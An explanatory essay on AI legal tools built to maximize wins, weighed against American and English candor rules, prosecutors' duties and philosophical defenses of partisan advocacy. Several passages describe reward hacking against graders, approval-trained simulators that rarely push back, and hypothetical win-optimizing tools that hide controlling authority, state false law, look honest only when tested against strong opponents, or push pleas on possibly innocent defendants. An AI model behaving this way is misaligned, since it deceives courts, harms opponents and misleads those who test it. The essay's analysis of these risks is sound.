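# AI legal tools that optimize for winning: candor to the court and just outcomes

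## What does it mean to optimize a legal tool for winning?

Legal AI tools help lawyers, and people without lawyers, research the law, predict how cases will end, draft arguments and plan litigation. Whoever builds or uses such a tool has to choose what it should optimize for, and an obvious choice is winning for the client. Suppose a drafting tool is preparing a brief for a tenant who faces eviction. It finds a decision of the state's highest court that goes against the tenant on the main point, and the landlord's lawyer has missed it. A separate program uses the text of the brief to estimate the tenant's chance of winning, which comes out at 48% if the brief discusses the decision and 61% if it doesn't. A tool that keeps whichever version scores higher will leave the decision out. A lawyer who knowingly left it out in an American court would break a rule of professional conduct.

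That rule is part of the adversary system, in which each side presents its own case and a neutral judge or jury decides. Courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries use this system. The judge does not normally look for witnesses or documents, and depends on the two sides for the facts and much of the legal research. Each side has a strong incentive to present what helps it and keep quiet about the rest.

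An advocate in this system owes loyalty to both the client and the tribunal, meaning the court, arbitrator or other body that decides the dispute. Loyalty to the client calls for zealous advocacy, which means pursuing the client's lawful aims with full commitment within the rules. Loyalty to the tribunal calls for candor, the duty not to mislead it, which includes disclosing certain adverse authority, meaning statutes or decided cases that count against the client. A lawyer can usually honor both loyalties by citing the bad case and arguing that the client's situation differs. In the tenant's brief they conflict, because the client does better if the court never hears of the decision. A human lawyer tempted to hide it also risks losing their license and may have to face the same judge next month. None of these considerations affects the 48 and the 61 unless a designer includes it.

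### Predicting, drafting and training

"Optimizing for wins" can refer to software that only forecasts results, software that argues a side on request, or a model whose training rewards something like a win. Companies sell forecasting and drafting tools, but as far as the public record shows, training on wins has been confined to research.

Outcome prediction means estimating from case information how a court will decide or how a case will end. In August 2025 the New York company Pre/Dicta was selling forecasts of rulings on federal motions. It had built its models on 15 million past federal cases, with 50 to 100 data points for each, according to LawSites' *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025). The data points describe the parties, the law firms and the judge, including the judge's education, political affiliation and net worth. The software finds past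 cases with similar parties, firms and judges and estimates the odds from their outcomes. On that description, a strong claim and a weak one would get much the same forecast if the parties, firms and judge were the same. The company claims 85% accuracy on motions to dismiss, which ask a court to end a case at the outset. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often courts grant such motions.

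A forecasting tool writes nothing, so it cannot itself mislead a court, but its users can still use it to optimize for winning. Pre/Dicta lets them change the law firm, judge or venue while keeping the rest of the case fixed, and LawSites lists choosing counsel and venue shopping among the tool's intended uses.

AI drafting tools are in commercial use in 2026. In September, a cofounder of the legal AI company Harvey reported more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). Harvey uses GPT-6 Astra to draft from court information, case-law research and a firm's own documents, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A lawyer directs this kind of tool toward winning through the prompt, by telling a general-purpose model which side to argue.

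In *Automating oral argument* (July 2025), the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky tested how well a model could argue a case with prompting alone. He had argued *Williams v. Reed* before the United States Supreme Court in October 2024. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the key precedents and a few tips on addressing the Court, then had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He used a synthetic voice to read the answers and spliced them into the official recording. He concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Claude's answers were clear and responsive, and several contained arguments he had not thought of.

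The test was informal. Unikowsky graded it himself, dropped a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers, and cleaned up the audio. The justices had also shaped their questions around a human's replies, so nobody could press Claude on a weak answer. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, repeated the exercise on *TikTok v. Garland*, a federal appeals case, and got similarly impressive answers. One initial response included arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after a judge pressed him. But when a question contained a made-up account of what an earlier court had decided, the model reasoned from it as if it were true.

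In his test of Claude, Unikowsky asked for three ways the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, helped his case. The amendment has nothing to do with the case, and Claude was reluctant to answer. After he insisted and called it a direct order, Claude produced three fluent paragraphs. Unikowsky offers this as proof of quick thinking, and it is, but his order also overrode Claude's first response, which was correct.

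Reinforcement learning builds the aim into the model itself by training it to raise a numerical reward. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Harvey says it trained Tenet, its first model, this way. Each practice task has a request of the kind a law-firm partner might write, a file of client documents, and an expert rubric with about 50 pass-or-fail points on average. Another language model grades the work. The reward combines the share of points met with the number of legal issues solved, and adds a bonus for a perfect score. The training target is therefore something like a supervising lawyer's approval, not a court's ruling. It is unclear whether Tenet counts as a commercial tool, because Harvey (2026) announced it on August 18 as part of a new product, but the company's technical account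 still refers to bringing the work from research to production.

Real verdicts would be hard to use as a training reward because they arrive months or years after the work, each case yields only one, and that verdict may have little to do with the brief. A simulated judge can rule thousands of times a day. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a number of simulated courts, including AgentCourt, where AI lawyers argue against each other and build up knowledge from the contests, and LegalSim, which researchers use to find strategies that are procedurally valid but harmful. No known commercial product learns from case wins, but the survey's information on these products comes mainly from press releases, documentation and vendors' websites, so one could easily exist unnoticed.

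Lawyers can also get much of the effect without training a model to win, by selecting among drafts. According to Stanford CodeX's directory entry *Courtroom*, last reviewed in June 2026, the New York startup Courtroom sells law firms simulations for testing briefs and arguments before trial. A lawyer could have a drafting tool write forty versions of a brief, run them all through a simulator and file whichever does best.

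### When the score becomes the goal

All of these methods optimize a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. Some proxy is unavoidable because nobody can express "good advocacy" directly as a number. But a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in the 1970s.

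Part of this is ordinary statistics. Suppose the forty drafts differ in their real chance of winning, and the simulator's errors are about as large as those differences and unrelated to them. The best-scoring draft scores ten points above the average. If both the differences and the errors follow a bell curve, only about five of those points are real, because choosing the highest score selects for errors in a draft's favor as well as for good briefs. In general, the real share of the gain is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. The lawyer still gets a better brief than average, but the improvement is smaller than the score indicates.

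Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the designers meant to reward, can do more harm. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* warns that a capable model can exploit weaknesses in the grader or the rubric. For example, a rubric might give a point for each argument backed by a decided case. If the grader checks only that a citation is present, a model can earn the point by citing an unrelated case, and training will then make it do so more often.

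Human approval is also a proxy. Developers commonly train models on which answers people prefer, and this tends to discourage the models from disagreeing with users. In *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found this effect in simulators that play a Supreme Court justice for lawyers rehearsing an argument, a use of AI that the advocate Neal Katyal had publicized after arguing the 2025 tariffs case. Human evaluators, including law students, often rated the simulated questions as highly as real ones, but the simulators rarely objected to what advocates did. Even the best simulator objected in fewer than 40% of tests when advocates deliberately broke courtroom etiquette. The simulators also let advocates switch to their opponent's position mid-argument without objection more than 90% of the time.

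### From a score to the merits

The tenant's brief relies on several stand-ins. The predicted chance of winning, or a grader's score, stands in for an actual win, and the win stands in for the client's real interests. The adversary system, in turn, treats each advocate's service to a client as a means to a result that follows the merits, meaning what the law and the true facts support, regardless of who argues better. Any of these substitutions can fail while the others hold.

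A high score from the software may not lead to a win. A lawyer who has rehearsed only against an agreeable simulator may go to court with an argument that contradicts itself. The first judge to speak will notice the contradiction, and the client will lose a case that the software rated as strong.

Winning in court may not serve the client. Suppose a small manufacturer sues its largest customer over an unpaid invoice, and the customer offers to pay most of the bill and renew the contract. Software that counts only judgments won will favor a trial over that settlement. The manufacturer goes to trial and recovers the full amount, but the customer never orders from it again.

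A result that serves the client perfectly may be wrong on the merits. If a tenant wins because the court never learned of a controlling decision, the tenant keeps the apartment, but the landlord loses a case that the law supported. If the ruling becomes a precedent, other landlords may lose such cases too. A result can also be wrong without any deception, as when an employer with a bad case files one permitted motion after another until a former employee of modest means accepts a fraction of what the employer owes.

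Commercial pressure corrects these failures very unevenly. Clients who lose in court, or who win but lose a customer as a result, will complain or change vendors, which gives developers good reason to fix the tool. Neither the tenant nor the employer will complain. A developer who makes the score track real wins more closely fixes the fault that hurts clients, but may also make the software better at finding wins of this kind.

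The adversary system deliberately lets advocates press the case of people who may be in the wrong, and relies on the opponent and the judge to correct for it. Unikowsky expects AI to strengthen that correction. If one lawyer performs at seven out of ten and the other at four, and AI raises both to eight, the court hears better argument from each side and the gap in skill no longer distracts it. He also expects people with weak lawyers or none to use it first. This argument works well for the tenant's brief, since precedents are public and a landlord with an equally capable tool would probably find the missing decision and cite it. It is weaker when only one side has the tool, and weaker still when the brief leaves out a fact that only the client knows.

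## What must an advocate tell the court, and what may be left out?

American rules require lawyers to tell the court about any controlling decision they know of that goes against their client, if the other side does not. But lawyers may usually keep quiet about damaging facts they know, and the rules often require them to do so.

Most of these duties come from the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organization, adopted in 1983. The Model Rules have no legal force of their own. Each state's highest court sets the rules for that state's lawyers, usually by adopting the ABA's text with some changes, and can suspend or disbar a lawyer who breaks them. The ABA treats the comments published with the rules as guidance that adds no obligations.

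### How hard must a lawyer try to win?

Under Rule 1.2, the client chooses the objectives, and the lawyer consults the client about how to pursue them. The client also decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify, according to Widener University's *Excerpts from Delaware Lawyers' Rules of Professional Conduct*. If the small manufacturer wants to accept its customer's settlement offer, the lawyer must follow that decision, however good the odds at trial.

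Lawyers often describe their duty to the client as zeal, but the current rules would give little support to a vendor who argued that a tool built to maximize wins simply helps them fulfill it. According to Stevens's *Defining ‘zealous representation’*, the ABA's 1908 canons called for "warm zeal" and its 1969 code for zealous representation within the bounds of the law. Rule 1.3 now requires only reasonable diligence and promptness. Harrington and Benecchi count four appearances of "zeal" and related words in the Model Rules, all of them outside the rules themselves. One is in the comment to Rule 1.3, which also appears in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Diligence* (1985). The comment calls for zeal in advocacy but adds that a lawyer need not "press for every advantage" available to the client.

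States disagree about the word "zeal." Ohio deleted it from the comment because lawyers often use it to excuse unprofessional behavior, according to the notes in *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.3*. Massachusetts kept it in the rule itself, under which a lawyer "should" represent a client zealously within the bounds of the law (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.3*). In most states, a lawyer can give a sick opponent another week to file even if refusing would slightly help the client, but a program that maximizes the predicted chance of winning would recommend refusing.

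Rule 3.1 bars frivolous claims and defenses. A lawyer needs some basis in law and fact, which can be a good-faith argument for changing the law (Missouri Supreme Court, *Meritorious Claims and Contentions*, 1993). Under the comment published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, an action can be proper even if the lawyer believes the client will lose. An outcome predictor therefore cannot screen out frivolous claims. A new legal theory with a 3% chance of success may be proper, and a baseless suit may have a good chance of producing a payment because settling is cheaper for the defendant than fighting.

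In federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure adds a check that applies regardless of what the lawyer actually knew. Anyone who files a paper, including a person without a lawyer, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay. The filer also certifies that the legal arguments are at least nonfrivolous and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. Courts can sanction violations, but an opponent who wants sanctions must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw the paper. Missouri's *Pleadings, Motions, and Hearings* requires a similar certification in state court.

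A lawyer who files a made-up citation without looking it up may not have knowingly lied, but will struggle to show the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires. The rule is less strict about omissions. In *Golden Eagle v. Burroughs* (1986), a federal appeals court reversed sanctions against a law firm that had left out contrary decisions, and refused to interpret the rule as imposing a general duty to cite them.

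### The duty of candor

Rule 3.3 is the main source of the duty of candor. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985) follows the ABA's wording in its central provisions. A lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to the tribunal, and must correct an earlier statement that turns out to be false and material. A lawyer also must not offer evidence that the lawyer knows to be false, or knowingly fail to disclose certain adverse authority. The lawyer in the tenant's case would be violating the disclosure requirement.

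This last provision covers law, not facts. A lawyer has to disclose an authority only if it comes from the controlling jurisdiction and is directly adverse, the lawyer knows about it, and the other side has missed it. So a lawyer can normally leave out decisions by another state's courts.

Lawyers can disagree about what counts as directly adverse. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* reports that in 1949 an ABA committee proposed a broad test, which asks whether the court should clearly consider the overlooked decision. Judges tend to be suspicious of lawyers who read the phrase narrowly. In *Prince George's County v. Massey* (1996), a federal court in Maryland called it a "bold and risky gambit" to omit a case on the ground that it was only tangentially adverse.

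The larger gap is the requirement that the lawyer actually know of the case, although a court or disciplinary body can infer knowledge from the circumstances. A lawyer who misses a case through careless research may have breached the duty of competence, but not this one. Susan Saab Fortney, a law professor at Texas A&M, told the ABA Journal that the provision is hard to enforce because, if the other side also missed the case, there may be little proof that the lawyer had found it. Some published violations are unusually easy to prove. In *State v. Tyler* (2001), an Alaska defense lawyer failed to cite a leading case in which he had been the lawyer. Most omissions leave no such evidence, so the published decisions probably undercount them badly. It is unsettled how "knowingly" applies when software has processed a case but no lawyer has read it.

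The ban on false evidence also applies only when the lawyer knows the evidence is false. A lawyer who reasonably believes, but doesn't know, that a witness is lying may either call the witness or refuse to. The exception is the lawyer's own client in a criminal case, who has the right to testify unless the lawyer knows the testimony will be false. But a lawyer cannot ignore an obvious falsehood. Meagan Cauda and Dana Hrelic, two Connecticut litigators writing in Family Advocate in 2026, discuss a client who seems to be falsifying the accounts before a business valuation. They advise against using the client's figures unless the lawyer can verify them.

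Once false evidence has reached the court, the lawyer must first urge the client in private to correct it. If that fails, the lawyer may have to withdraw from the case. If the court refuses permission to withdraw, or withdrawing would not undo the damage, the lawyer must tell the court enough to fix the problem, even if this exposes confidential information and leads to a perjury charge against the client. The duty lasts until the final judgment has been affirmed on appeal or the time to appeal has run out. Not every jurisdiction requires this much. According to the D.C. Bar, a lawyer in Washington, D.C., need not correct their own earlier false statement if doing so would reveal information that the confidentiality rule protects.

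A lawyer must disclose the most when the other side is absent. A lawyer who asks a judge for an emergency order before the opponent can appear must disclose every material fact the lawyer knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, including facts that hurt the client's case. In an ordinary hearing, the court relies on the opponent to present those harmful facts.

Relying on the opponent to present the other side is less safe when the opponent appears but has no lawyer. In the preamble to the Model Rules, the ABA reasons that a zealous lawyer can assume justice is being done "when an opposing party is well represented." Rule 3.3 has no corresponding provision for opponents who are not well represented. A lawyer facing a self-represented litigant must still disclose controlling adverse authority, but has no general duty to volunteer facts that a competent opponent would have found.

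### What a lawyer may keep back

Lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts that hurt the client, and Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, usually forbids it. A lawyer may not reveal information relating to the representation without the client's consent, with limited exceptions such as preventing a death or serious injury. The rule exists because, according to the comments published by the Delaware Courts, clients will speak frankly about embarrassing or damaging matters only if they trust the lawyer to keep them private. A lawyer who hears about a planned wrong can also try to talk the client out of it.

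The other side can still get harmful facts through discovery, the stage before trial when each party can demand documents and testimony from the other. Rule 3.4 forbids lawyers from unlawfully destroying or concealing evidence or falsifying it, and requires them to make a serious effort to answer proper requests. But the opponent usually has to ask for harmful documents. Federal procedure requires each side to hand over some material automatically, but the documents covered are mainly ones that a party may use to support its own case.

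Lawyers also have some freedom in how they present what they disclose. Cauda and Hrelic write that a lawyer may exaggerate the strength of a case or put a favorable spin on the evidence, as long as the lawyer doesn't knowingly say anything false. But leaving something out is sometimes equivalent to misstating it. Suppose a lawyer tells the judge that a tenant "sent the landlord a check for the March rent," knowing that the check bounced. The statement is true, but the judge will probably conclude that the tenant paid.

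Rule 4.1 covers statements to people outside the court, including the other side in a negotiation. It forbids knowingly false statements of material fact or law but allows ordinary bargaining. A lawyer can usually say that a client won't take less than $50,000 when the client would accept $40,000, because negotiators don't normally treat such claims as statements of fact. Rule 8.4(c) is broader and forbids all lawyers from engaging in "dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation" in any setting (ABA, 2024). Unlike Rules 3.3 and 4.1, it does not contain the word "knowingly."

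### One brief, four decisions

Suppose a bakery's oven breaks down in December, and the bakery loses its holiday sales and sues the manufacturer. The contract limits any claim to the price of the oven, but the bakery also wants its lost profits. Its lawyer finds a decision of the state's highest court that enforced the same kind of limit between two businesses, and a similar decision from a neighboring state. The manufacturer's lawyer has cited neither decision. The bakery's files contain an email in which the owner tells a manager to skip the oven's autumn service, and the manufacturer's lawyer doesn't know about it. The bakery's lawyer is also considering a second claim, that the manufacturer should have warned buyers about a faulty part. No court in the state has ruled on that theory, and only one court elsewhere has accepted it.

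The lawyer must cite the home-state decision, and can then argue that the bakery's contract is different or that the earlier court got the law wrong. A program that does whatever raises the predicted chance of winning would instead estimate how likely the judge is to find the decision anyway. Suppose the bakery has a 45% chance of winning if the brief cites the decision and argues that the contract is different. If the brief leaves it out, the bakery has a 60% chance if the judge never learns of it, but only 30% if the judge finds it and stops trusting the bakery's lawyer. If the judge finds it with probability *p*, leaving it out gives a 60 − 30*p* percent chance of winning, which is better than 45% whenever *p* is below one half. The program would therefore cite adverse cases against strong opponents, who would probably find them, and leave them out against weak opponents, so it could look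 honest if it were tested only against good lawyers.

The neighboring state's decision isn't binding on this court, so the lawyer may leave it out, and the program would probably do the same. The lawyer may not write that courts elsewhere have always refused to enforce such limits, because that would be a false statement of law, but the program would write it if that raised its score.

The lawyer doesn't have to mention the email in the brief, and shouldn't without the client's consent. But if the manufacturer asks for messages about the oven's maintenance, the bakery has to hand it over. The lawyer also may not write that the bakery serviced the oven on schedule, or put the owner on the stand to say so. Training a tool only to win would reward it for making that claim, and for reading the manufacturer's request so narrowly that the email falls outside it. A tool trained only to be as forthcoming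 as possible might put the email in the brief, and a lawyer who filed that brief without the client's consent would breach the duty of confidentiality.

The lawyer may include the warning claim if there is a good-faith argument for extending the law and some factual basis for thinking the part was faulty. Whether a program built to win would include it depends on how the program counts wins. A program that maximizes the bakery's chance of recovering something will include the claim if it helps even slightly, and might add a baseless one to push the manufacturer toward a settlement. A program scored on the percentage of its claims that succeed will drop the warning claim, because a likely loss lowers its average. Dropping it breaks no rule of candor, but could deprive the bakery of a legitimate chance to recover. It would also slow the development of the law, since courts often change the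 law in cases that the lawyers expected to lose.

### Guidance on AI

The ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, its first formal ethics opinion on generative AI, in July 2024. Such opinions interpret the Model Rules but don't bind courts. Opinion 512 applies the existing candor rules. Before filing anything an AI tool helped produce, lawyers must review it and correct its errors, including false citations, misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and failures to include controlling authority. The omission in the tenant's brief is an error of this last kind. Even an unintentional misstatement to a court can involve misrepresentation under Rule 8.4(c). Lawyers also need to check whether the court requires them to disclose their use of AI.

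Later guidance has focused on fabricated citations. In *Nolan v. Land of the Free* (2025), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Unit 3*, a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. It warned that the responsible lawyer should personally read and verify every citation in a filing. In England, the High Court ruled in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. Cauda and Hrelic apply the same caution to a lead lawyer who signs a motion that an associate researched with AI. They also report that some states have begun to change their ethics rules.

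A lawyer who reads every case cited in a brief will catch invented cases but not missing ones. In the tenant's brief, each cited case is real and supports the argument. To discover the omitted decision, the lawyer has to research the question independently or ask the tool for the strongest authority on the other side. A lawyer who does neither may never learn of the decision, and so may not have knowingly concealed it. Opinion 512 calls for a check that would catch the omission, but a busy lawyer has less reason to look for a missing case than for a fake one, which can bring a public sanction.

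### England and Wales

Advocates in England and Wales have a broader duty to disclose adverse law. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, they owe the court a duty to act with independence in the interests of justice, which overrides their duty to the client where the two conflict. Barristers, who specialize in courtroom advocacy, must not mislead the court knowingly or recklessly, and recklessness includes not caring whether a statement is true. They must also take reasonable steps to put all relevant decisions and legislation before the court, including those that hurt the client's case. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, considers this particularly important when the opponent has no lawyer.

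The bakery's barrister could therefore breach the duty by filing a tool's draft without looking for adverse decisions, even if they didn't know that the home-state decision, or its English equivalent, existed. An American lawyer who did the same would probably not violate the disclosure provision of Rule 3.3. The English rule for solicitors, who handle most work outside the courtroom, is closer to the American one. It covers authorities that the solicitor knows about and that are likely to materially affect the outcome.

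English advocates, like American ones, generally do not volunteer harmful facts, but English procedure does more to bring out harmful documents. Where a court orders standard disclosure, each party must disclose documents that damage its own case, so the bakery would have to disclose the email without a specific request. If the owner refused, the barrister would have to stop acting for the bakery but could not tell the court about the email. The English duty to the court overrides loyalty to the client but leaves confidentiality largely in place. An American lawyer whose client has given false testimony may have to reveal it, so in this respect the American rule requires more disclosure.

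### Why prosecutors are different

Criminal prosecutors are not supposed to treat winning as the goal. In *Berger v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court threw out a conviction in a counterfeiting case after a federal prosecutor misstated testimony and hinted at personal knowledge of facts not in evidence. As Ortman (2023) summarizes it, a prosecutor's responsibility is not to "win a case" but to see "that justice shall be done." The Court said a prosecutor may strike hard blows, but not foul ones.

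*Rule 3.8*, from Texas's association of district and county attorneys (TDCAA), sets out the specific duties that Model Rule 3.8 gives prosecutors. A prosecutor must not pursue a charge that they know lacks probable cause. They must give the defense, in good time, all the evidence they know of that tends to show innocence or make the offense less serious. If a prosecutor learns of new, credible and material evidence that a convicted person is probably innocent, they must disclose it promptly and, if the conviction came from their own jurisdiction, investigate. If there is clear and convincing evidence that a person convicted in their jurisdiction is innocent, they must try to undo the conviction. The bakery's lawyer could wait for the manufacturer to ask about the damaging email, but a prosecutor would have to hand over a document that damaging to the state's case without being asked.

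The ABA's separate standards for prosecutors, which Open Casebook reprints, make it their primary duty to seek justice, "not merely to convict," which sometimes means not bringing charges. But Ortman argues that prosecutors routinely favor low-cost, low-risk convictions over justice. Some use pretrial detention to get defendants to accept plea deals for time already served, and others threaten disproportionately severe charges.

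A prosecution tool scored on convictions would learn to recommend these tactics if they worked. Suppose a man has spent two months in jail awaiting trial for a burglary, and the only witness has just changed her description of the burglar. The tool estimates a 40% chance of conviction at trial, but a 90% chance that he will plead guilty if the prosecutor offers time served, because he could go home that day. So it recommends the offer. An innocent man would have much the same reason to accept, so his plea would be weak evidence that he committed the burglary. Rule 3.8 requires the prosecutor to tell the defense about the changed description. Disclosing it would probably make him less willing to plead guilty and so lower the tool's score.

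Changing the way the tool counts convictions does not solve the problem. If it maximizes the number of convictions, dropping a charge against an innocent person counts as a lost chance to convict. If it maximizes the percentage of charges that end in conviction, it will favor easy cases. It might recommend charging ten people with drug possession and passing over a serious assault that depends on one credible witness. Under either measure, a wrongful conviction raises the tool's score as much as a correct one.

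A tool for defense lawyers could be optimized for acquittals with less conflict between winning and the lawyer's duties. Rule 3.1 lets a defense lawyer make the state prove every element of the charge, even if the client is guilty. Many tactics that lead to an acquittal are therefore part of the job, but the lawyer may not offer testimony they know is false or knowingly hide controlling law from the court.

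## Is partisan advocacy morally defensible?

The rules allow a defense lawyer to make the state prove its case against a client the lawyer knows is guilty, and they allow the bakery's lawyer to say nothing about the email until the manufacturer asks for it. But conduct the rules allow can still be wrong. Outside court, most people would think badly of someone who helped a friend collect money by keeping quiet about such an email. Defenders of partisan advocacy have to explain why it is acceptable for a lawyer to do the same for a fee.

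The best-known arguments on this question date from 1958 to 2010 and concern human lawyers. Applying them to AI advocates (AI systems that prepare or make arguments for one side of a dispute) requires inferring from their premises, and the people who made the arguments might not have accepted the conclusions.

### How partisans help a judge think

In 1958 a joint conference of the ABA and the Association of American Law Schools published a report by its chairmen, the Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall. They begin with a judge working without advocates. When the early evidence resembles a familiar kind of case, the judge, who needs a theory to guide the inquiry, assumes the case is of that kind and then tends to notice evidence that fits. In the bakery's suit, such a judge might see a broken oven and a contract that limits claims, label the case a routine contract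 dispute, and never ask whether the manufacturer knew about a faulty part. Fuller and Randall argue that two committed advocates prevent this by keeping rival interpretations open until the judge has explored both.

They doubt that the judge could argue both sides alone. To build the best case for a party, the judge would need real sympathy with that party, and would then have to distrust the ideas this sympathy produced and perhaps reject them. Few people could do this for both sides in the same case.

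That is a claim about human psychology, and it may not carry over to language models. A judge could ask a model for the strongest brief for the bakery and then, in a fresh session, for the strongest brief for the manufacturer. The model would write the second brief without any attachment to the first. If this works, Fuller and Randall have given a good reason for judges to read two one-sided briefs, but a weaker reason for the parties' own advocates to write them. Those advocates would still know facts that the judge's model was not given, and they would be less likely to share its blind spots.

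The 1958 report also sets a limit on partisanship. In a passage quoted in Luban (2005), *Lawyers as Upholders of Human Dignity (When They Aren't Busy Assaulting It)*, advocates go wrong when their desire to win leads them to "muddy the headwaters of decision" instead of giving the judge a perspective the judge would otherwise lack. David Luban, who teaches law and philosophy at Georgetown, thinks this limit is largely right but suspects that almost every trial lawyer would reject it. Scoring a drafting tool on predicted wins would not discourage it from crossing this limit, because confusing the judge can raise the score as much as informing the judge.

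### The client's trust and the truth

Monroe Freedman, a law professor, put the client first even in the cases where this is hardest to defend. His 1966 article on the "three hardest questions" in criminal defense asked whether a lawyer may discredit a witness who the lawyer knows is telling the truth, put a client on the stand knowing the client will lie, and give legal advice that may tempt a client to lie. Freedman answered yes to all three. He writes in *Getting Honest About Client Perjury* (Freedman, 2008) that he first gave these answers in a lecture, and that they led to disbarment proceedings, which were dismissed after four months.

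He starts from three duties a defense lawyer is supposed to fulfill at once: to learn everything the client knows, keep it secret, and be candid with the court. A lawyer cannot fulfill all three if the client insists on lying. If lawyers respond by exposing the lie, clients will learn to tell them less and lawyers to avoid asking. An innocent client may suffer most, because frightened people sometimes hide the fact that would clear them.

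Freedman uses the example of an innocent man charged with robbery to defend discrediting a truthful witness. One witness mistakenly identifies the man as the robber. A second witness, an elderly woman who wears glasses, says she saw him nearby a few minutes earlier. She is right, and he has told his lawyer so. Her testimony makes the mistaken witness more believable. The man may go free if his lawyer can make the jury doubt her eyesight, but if the lawyer holds back because of what he said in confidence, he is worse off for having trusted his lawyer.

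Freedman (1998) later tied this position to the Constitution, arguing in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* that lawyers' duties should follow largely from the civil-libertarian values it protects. Freedman writes that an essential function of the adversary system is to maintain a free society in which individual rights are central. On this view, a trial that misses the truth but respects the defendant's rights still serves one of the system's purposes.

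Even Freedman thought lawyers may not coach a client's lie. The legal ethicist Stephen Gillers quotes his rule that if a client rejects the lawyer's advice and insists on lying, the lawyer should question the client in the normal way and argue the testimony to the jury as far as sound tactics justify. Gillers adds that Freedman wanted ethics rules to require this. A program that rehearsed a defendant's false story and suggested whichever wording a simulated jury found most convincing would be coaching. The law is now stricter than Freedman's rule. Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to correct a client's perjury, and in *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986) the Supreme Court held that a lawyer who had threatened to reveal planned perjury did not violate the defendant's right to counsel.

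The fullest reply to this way of thinking came from Marvin Frankel, who had been a federal trial judge in New York for nine years. In *The Search for Truth*, Frankel (1975) argues that the adversary system values truth too little. Courts leave most of the investigation to paid partisans and rarely learn what those partisans chose not to present. Historians and doctors, who also need to find out facts, don't work this way. Cross-examination can expose a liar, but the same techniques can make an honest witness look unreliable, as they would the elderly woman in Freedman's example. Frankel believes that winning and truth are incompatible for a considerable share of the lawyers trying cases at any given time. He admits that such claims rest on observation, reading and conversations with other judges, so they are a well-placed judge's estimate rather than a measured rate.

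Frankel had once hoped that more active judges could fix this, but his own experience changed his mind. An American trial judge has no investigative file and views the case from "a peak of Olympian ignorance," so a judge who interrupts to pursue the truth may be chasing a lead that better-informed lawyers have already ruled out. He proposed changing the lawyers' duties instead. Under his draft rule, unless a privilege applied, a lawyer would have to:

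- tell the court and the opponent about relevant evidence and witnesses that the lawyer did not plan to use;
- prevent or report untrue statements and misleading omissions by the client or a witness;
- question witnesses so as to bring out the whole truth.

The bakery's lawyer would have to hand over the email without being asked, because an ordinary message from an owner to a manager is not privileged.

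Frankel took some of the draft's wording from a securities regulation, and argued that lawyers could hardly call a standard unattainable when their business clients already had to meet it. But he had serious doubts about his own proposal. He asked why clients would pay for a lawyer whose loyalty was divided between them and the truth, and he worried about a legal profession that behaved too much like an arm of the government. If the choice were plainly between truth and liberty, he would choose liberty, but he thought lawyers could give up a good deal of trickery without facing that choice. Freedman disagreed, and in a later reply Frankel wrote that Freedman saw "ominous threats to the Constitution" in the book that grew out of the lecture.

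Frankel complained that a lawyer's "capacity for ignorance is large," and his draft would have held lawyers responsible for whatever they would have known with reasonable diligence. In 1975 a lawyer could not read every message a company had ever sent. AI software can now search them in an afternoon, so the same standard would cover far more. Courts would see more of the truth, but Freedman's worry would also grow, since clients who knew their own lawyer's software might turn up evidence for the other side would have good reason to keep files away from the lawyer.

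### When the system excuses the advocate

Lawyers who have harmed others on a client's behalf often defend themselves by saying they were playing their part in a system that works. Luban calls this the adversary system excuse. *Legal Ethics and Human Dignity*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes it as the claim that advocates' role shields them from moral responsibility for the larger effects of what they do for clients. Luban (2007), in *The adversary system excuse*, quotes an early objection from the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who said in 1831 that an advocate has no right to do for a client what the client, in good conscience, has no right to do.

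Luban accepts some appeals to a professional role. His earlier book *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) divides such an appeal into four claims: a general duty requires the act, the role requires the duty, the institution requires the role, and the institution does enough good to justify all of this. The excuse can therefore be no stronger than the case for the institution. Luban thinks that case is strong for criminal defense, where an aggressive advocate protects a person from a much more powerful state, but much weaker in most civil disputes. Nobody has shown that the adversary system finds the truth or protects rights better than the alternatives, and the main reason to keep it is that replacing it would be costly and might not help. Although this is a fair reason to keep the system, it does little to excuse a lawyer for seriously harming someone.

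Suppose a homeowner without a lawyer sues an insurer that refused to pay for storm damage. The insurer's AI advocate finds a persuasive argument that the policy excludes the damage. The best rebuttal is in a decision from another state, which the insurer's lawyer has no duty to cite. An opponent with a comparable tool would find that decision in minutes, but the homeowner doesn't know how to look for it. The insurer's lawyer would normally say that it was the other side's job to answer the argument. That excuse fails here at its last step, the claim that the adversary system is working, because the homeowner could not answer the argument.

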